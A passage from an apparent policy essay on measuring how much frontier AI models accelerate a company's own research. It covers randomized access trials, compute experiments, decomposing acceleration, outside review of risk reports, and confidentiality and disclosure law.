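At each release, the delay would deprive 240 people of a 20% gain for six weeks, a loss of 288 researcher-weeks. Over four releases in a year, the loss comes to nearly 5% of what the 480 researchers produce. A company that thinks it is in a race will be reluctant to accept that. It could delay 12 teams instead of 30, which would reduce the loss by 60% and make the interval only about a quarter wider.

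Several things could contaminate the comparison:

- Waiting teams may pick up code and ideas from teams with the new model, which hides some of the gain. Access logs show direct use of the model but would miss this.
- Waiting teams may postpone work that suits the new model, which makes the gain look too large. The company should keep measuring for several weeks after everyone has access.
- Teams with the new model may run more experiments and leave less computing power for everyone else. The gain would then look too large, because part of it would come at the other teams' expense. A fixed allowance for each team prevents this and also makes the result an estimate of researcher uplift.
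- The people who build and test the model can't wait for it. Excluding their teams keeps the comparison fair, but they may do the company's most important research.

This design measures only how much the newest model adds to the previous one. Measuring the gain over working without AI would require some teams to stop using it. If AI makes a team 2.5 times as productive, a team that goes a week without it loses 60% of that week's output. For ten teams of eight, the company would lose 48 researcher-weeks of output and pay whatever bonus persuades them to take part, which is much less than it would lose by delaying 30 teams' access to a new model at one release.

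But a one-week test could make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a team produces 100 units a week with AI and would eventually settle at 40 without it, a true uplift of 2.5. During a week without AI, the team might bring forward its planning and reading, leave the coding for later, and still produce 80 units. The company would estimate an uplift of only 1.25. Another team with the same true uplift might be halfway through a project in code that agents wrote and nobody on the team understands. It might produce only 20 units that week, which suggests an uplift of 5. Given three months, its members would learn the code, recover old skills and change their plans. A longer period without AI would reduce both errors, but the company would lose more output and more people would refuse to take part.

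Accidental outages need no setup, and nobody can rearrange their tasks in advance. However, most are probably too short to affect anything except activity logs, since a researcher can fill three hours with meetings. They may also coincide with unusually high demand, or stop experiments as well as AI agents. I would be surprised if they gave more than a rough check on the planned trials.

### Separating AI from other causes

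A trial can show how much AI helps a team, but the company still has to work out how much of its overall acceleration comes from AI. That depends on how much computing power limits research, which the same trial could help measure.

The company could give a random half of the teams 50% more computing power and the other half 50% less, keeping the total the same. It would randomize this separately from AI access. If the teams with three times as much computing power produce 1.5 times as much, the exponent on computing power is ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37. With the precision assumed above, four rounds would estimate it to within about 0.08. The estimate could still be too low for long-run decisions, because a team may not have enough good ideas ready to use the extra computing power within six weeks.

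The next step is to remove the effects of everything except AI. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as in the baseline period, and the company has 30% more researchers and 20% more computing power for experiments than its earlier trends would predict. Only growth above the trend counts, because the baseline pace already reflects the usual growth. With exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power, these increases explain a factor of 1.3^0.55 × 1.2^0.45 ≈ 1.25. That leaves a factor of 2.5/1.25 = 2.0, which a researcher uplift of 2.0^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5 would explain.

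A new training method might account for some of it instead. The last column assumes that people found such a method without AI and that the method made progress 1.3 times as fast.

| Exponent on labour | Implied uplift with no new method | Implied uplift with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The same acceleration is therefore compatible with an uplift of 1.8 or of more than 10. Publishing only the 3.5 would hide most of this uncertainty, so a company should choose the range of assumptions in advance and publish the whole table.

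To estimate what a method contributes, the company can train small models with and without it, but these tests can understate the method's value at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind most current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing power. Because the gain depends on scale, there is no unique way to divide it between the method and the larger scale. AI may also have helped people find the method, in which case the last column subtracts too much.

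### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic's policy already contains rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons. They publish their comments, including whether they think the public redactions are reasonable and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. They can also publish anything else that doesn't reveal confidential information. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have a family member or partner there.

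These are good rules, though Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also gives reviewers 30 days, while METR's assessment took eleven weeks. A month may be enough to judge an argument but not to recalculate the results behind it from the original records. For a measurement like this one, reviewers should be able to rerun the analysis and interview researchers they pick at random.

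The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The Trust can also request a review at other times, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report. On a literal reading, Anthropic's November decision may not trigger the automatic requirement, because it was based on expected models rather than existing ones. It would be simpler to require a review whenever the company decides, for any reason, that it has met the threshold.

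A single review would soon be out of date. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release, at least for the risk that AI pursues unintended goals. The argument applies to uplift too, since a company's researchers use new models before the public does. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months now brings as much progress as a year did before.

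Outsiders also need comparable figures. METR wants the same survey repeated inside the major AI companies, and with the same people over time, so that researchers can compare forecasts with later answers. Companies could report other figures in a short common format that gives the quantity measured, the baseline dates, the estimate and its interval, the results under each set of assumptions, and what the company withheld.

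### Confidentiality and the law

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. A breakdown of a company's computing power would show competitors how much it has and how productively it is used. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for initial training. Details of a successful method could directly help rivals move faster, which might make AI more dangerous as well as reduce profits at Anthropic or OpenAI.

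Outsiders can't rely on a company's unchecked figure. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investors. Companies have a much stronger case for keeping their methods secret than their results. If a company published that its progress is 1.9 times as fast as in 2024, with an uncertainty interval and a table of assumptions, competitors would learn very little about how to match it.

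Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals protect companies poorly when there are few of them, because each can subtract its own figure. Totals can also hide a speedup at a single company, which is the most important change to detect. If one of five equally weighted companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 20%. I think a better option is the two-tier system Toner and colleagues describe, which gives detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public, provided the public tier still names each company.

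Existing law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but not to measure uplift. It also protects whistleblowers at these companies. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power, but Toner and colleagues warn that it may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

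They suggest that the US government could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to require private reports. But they warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful about what they share, for example by giving their lawyers more say. That would be a loss, since some workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Rules written now could also require measures that soon stop being useful, as counts of typed code did once agents began writing code. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a measurement and an outside check, while leaving the choice of measures to a body that can update them.
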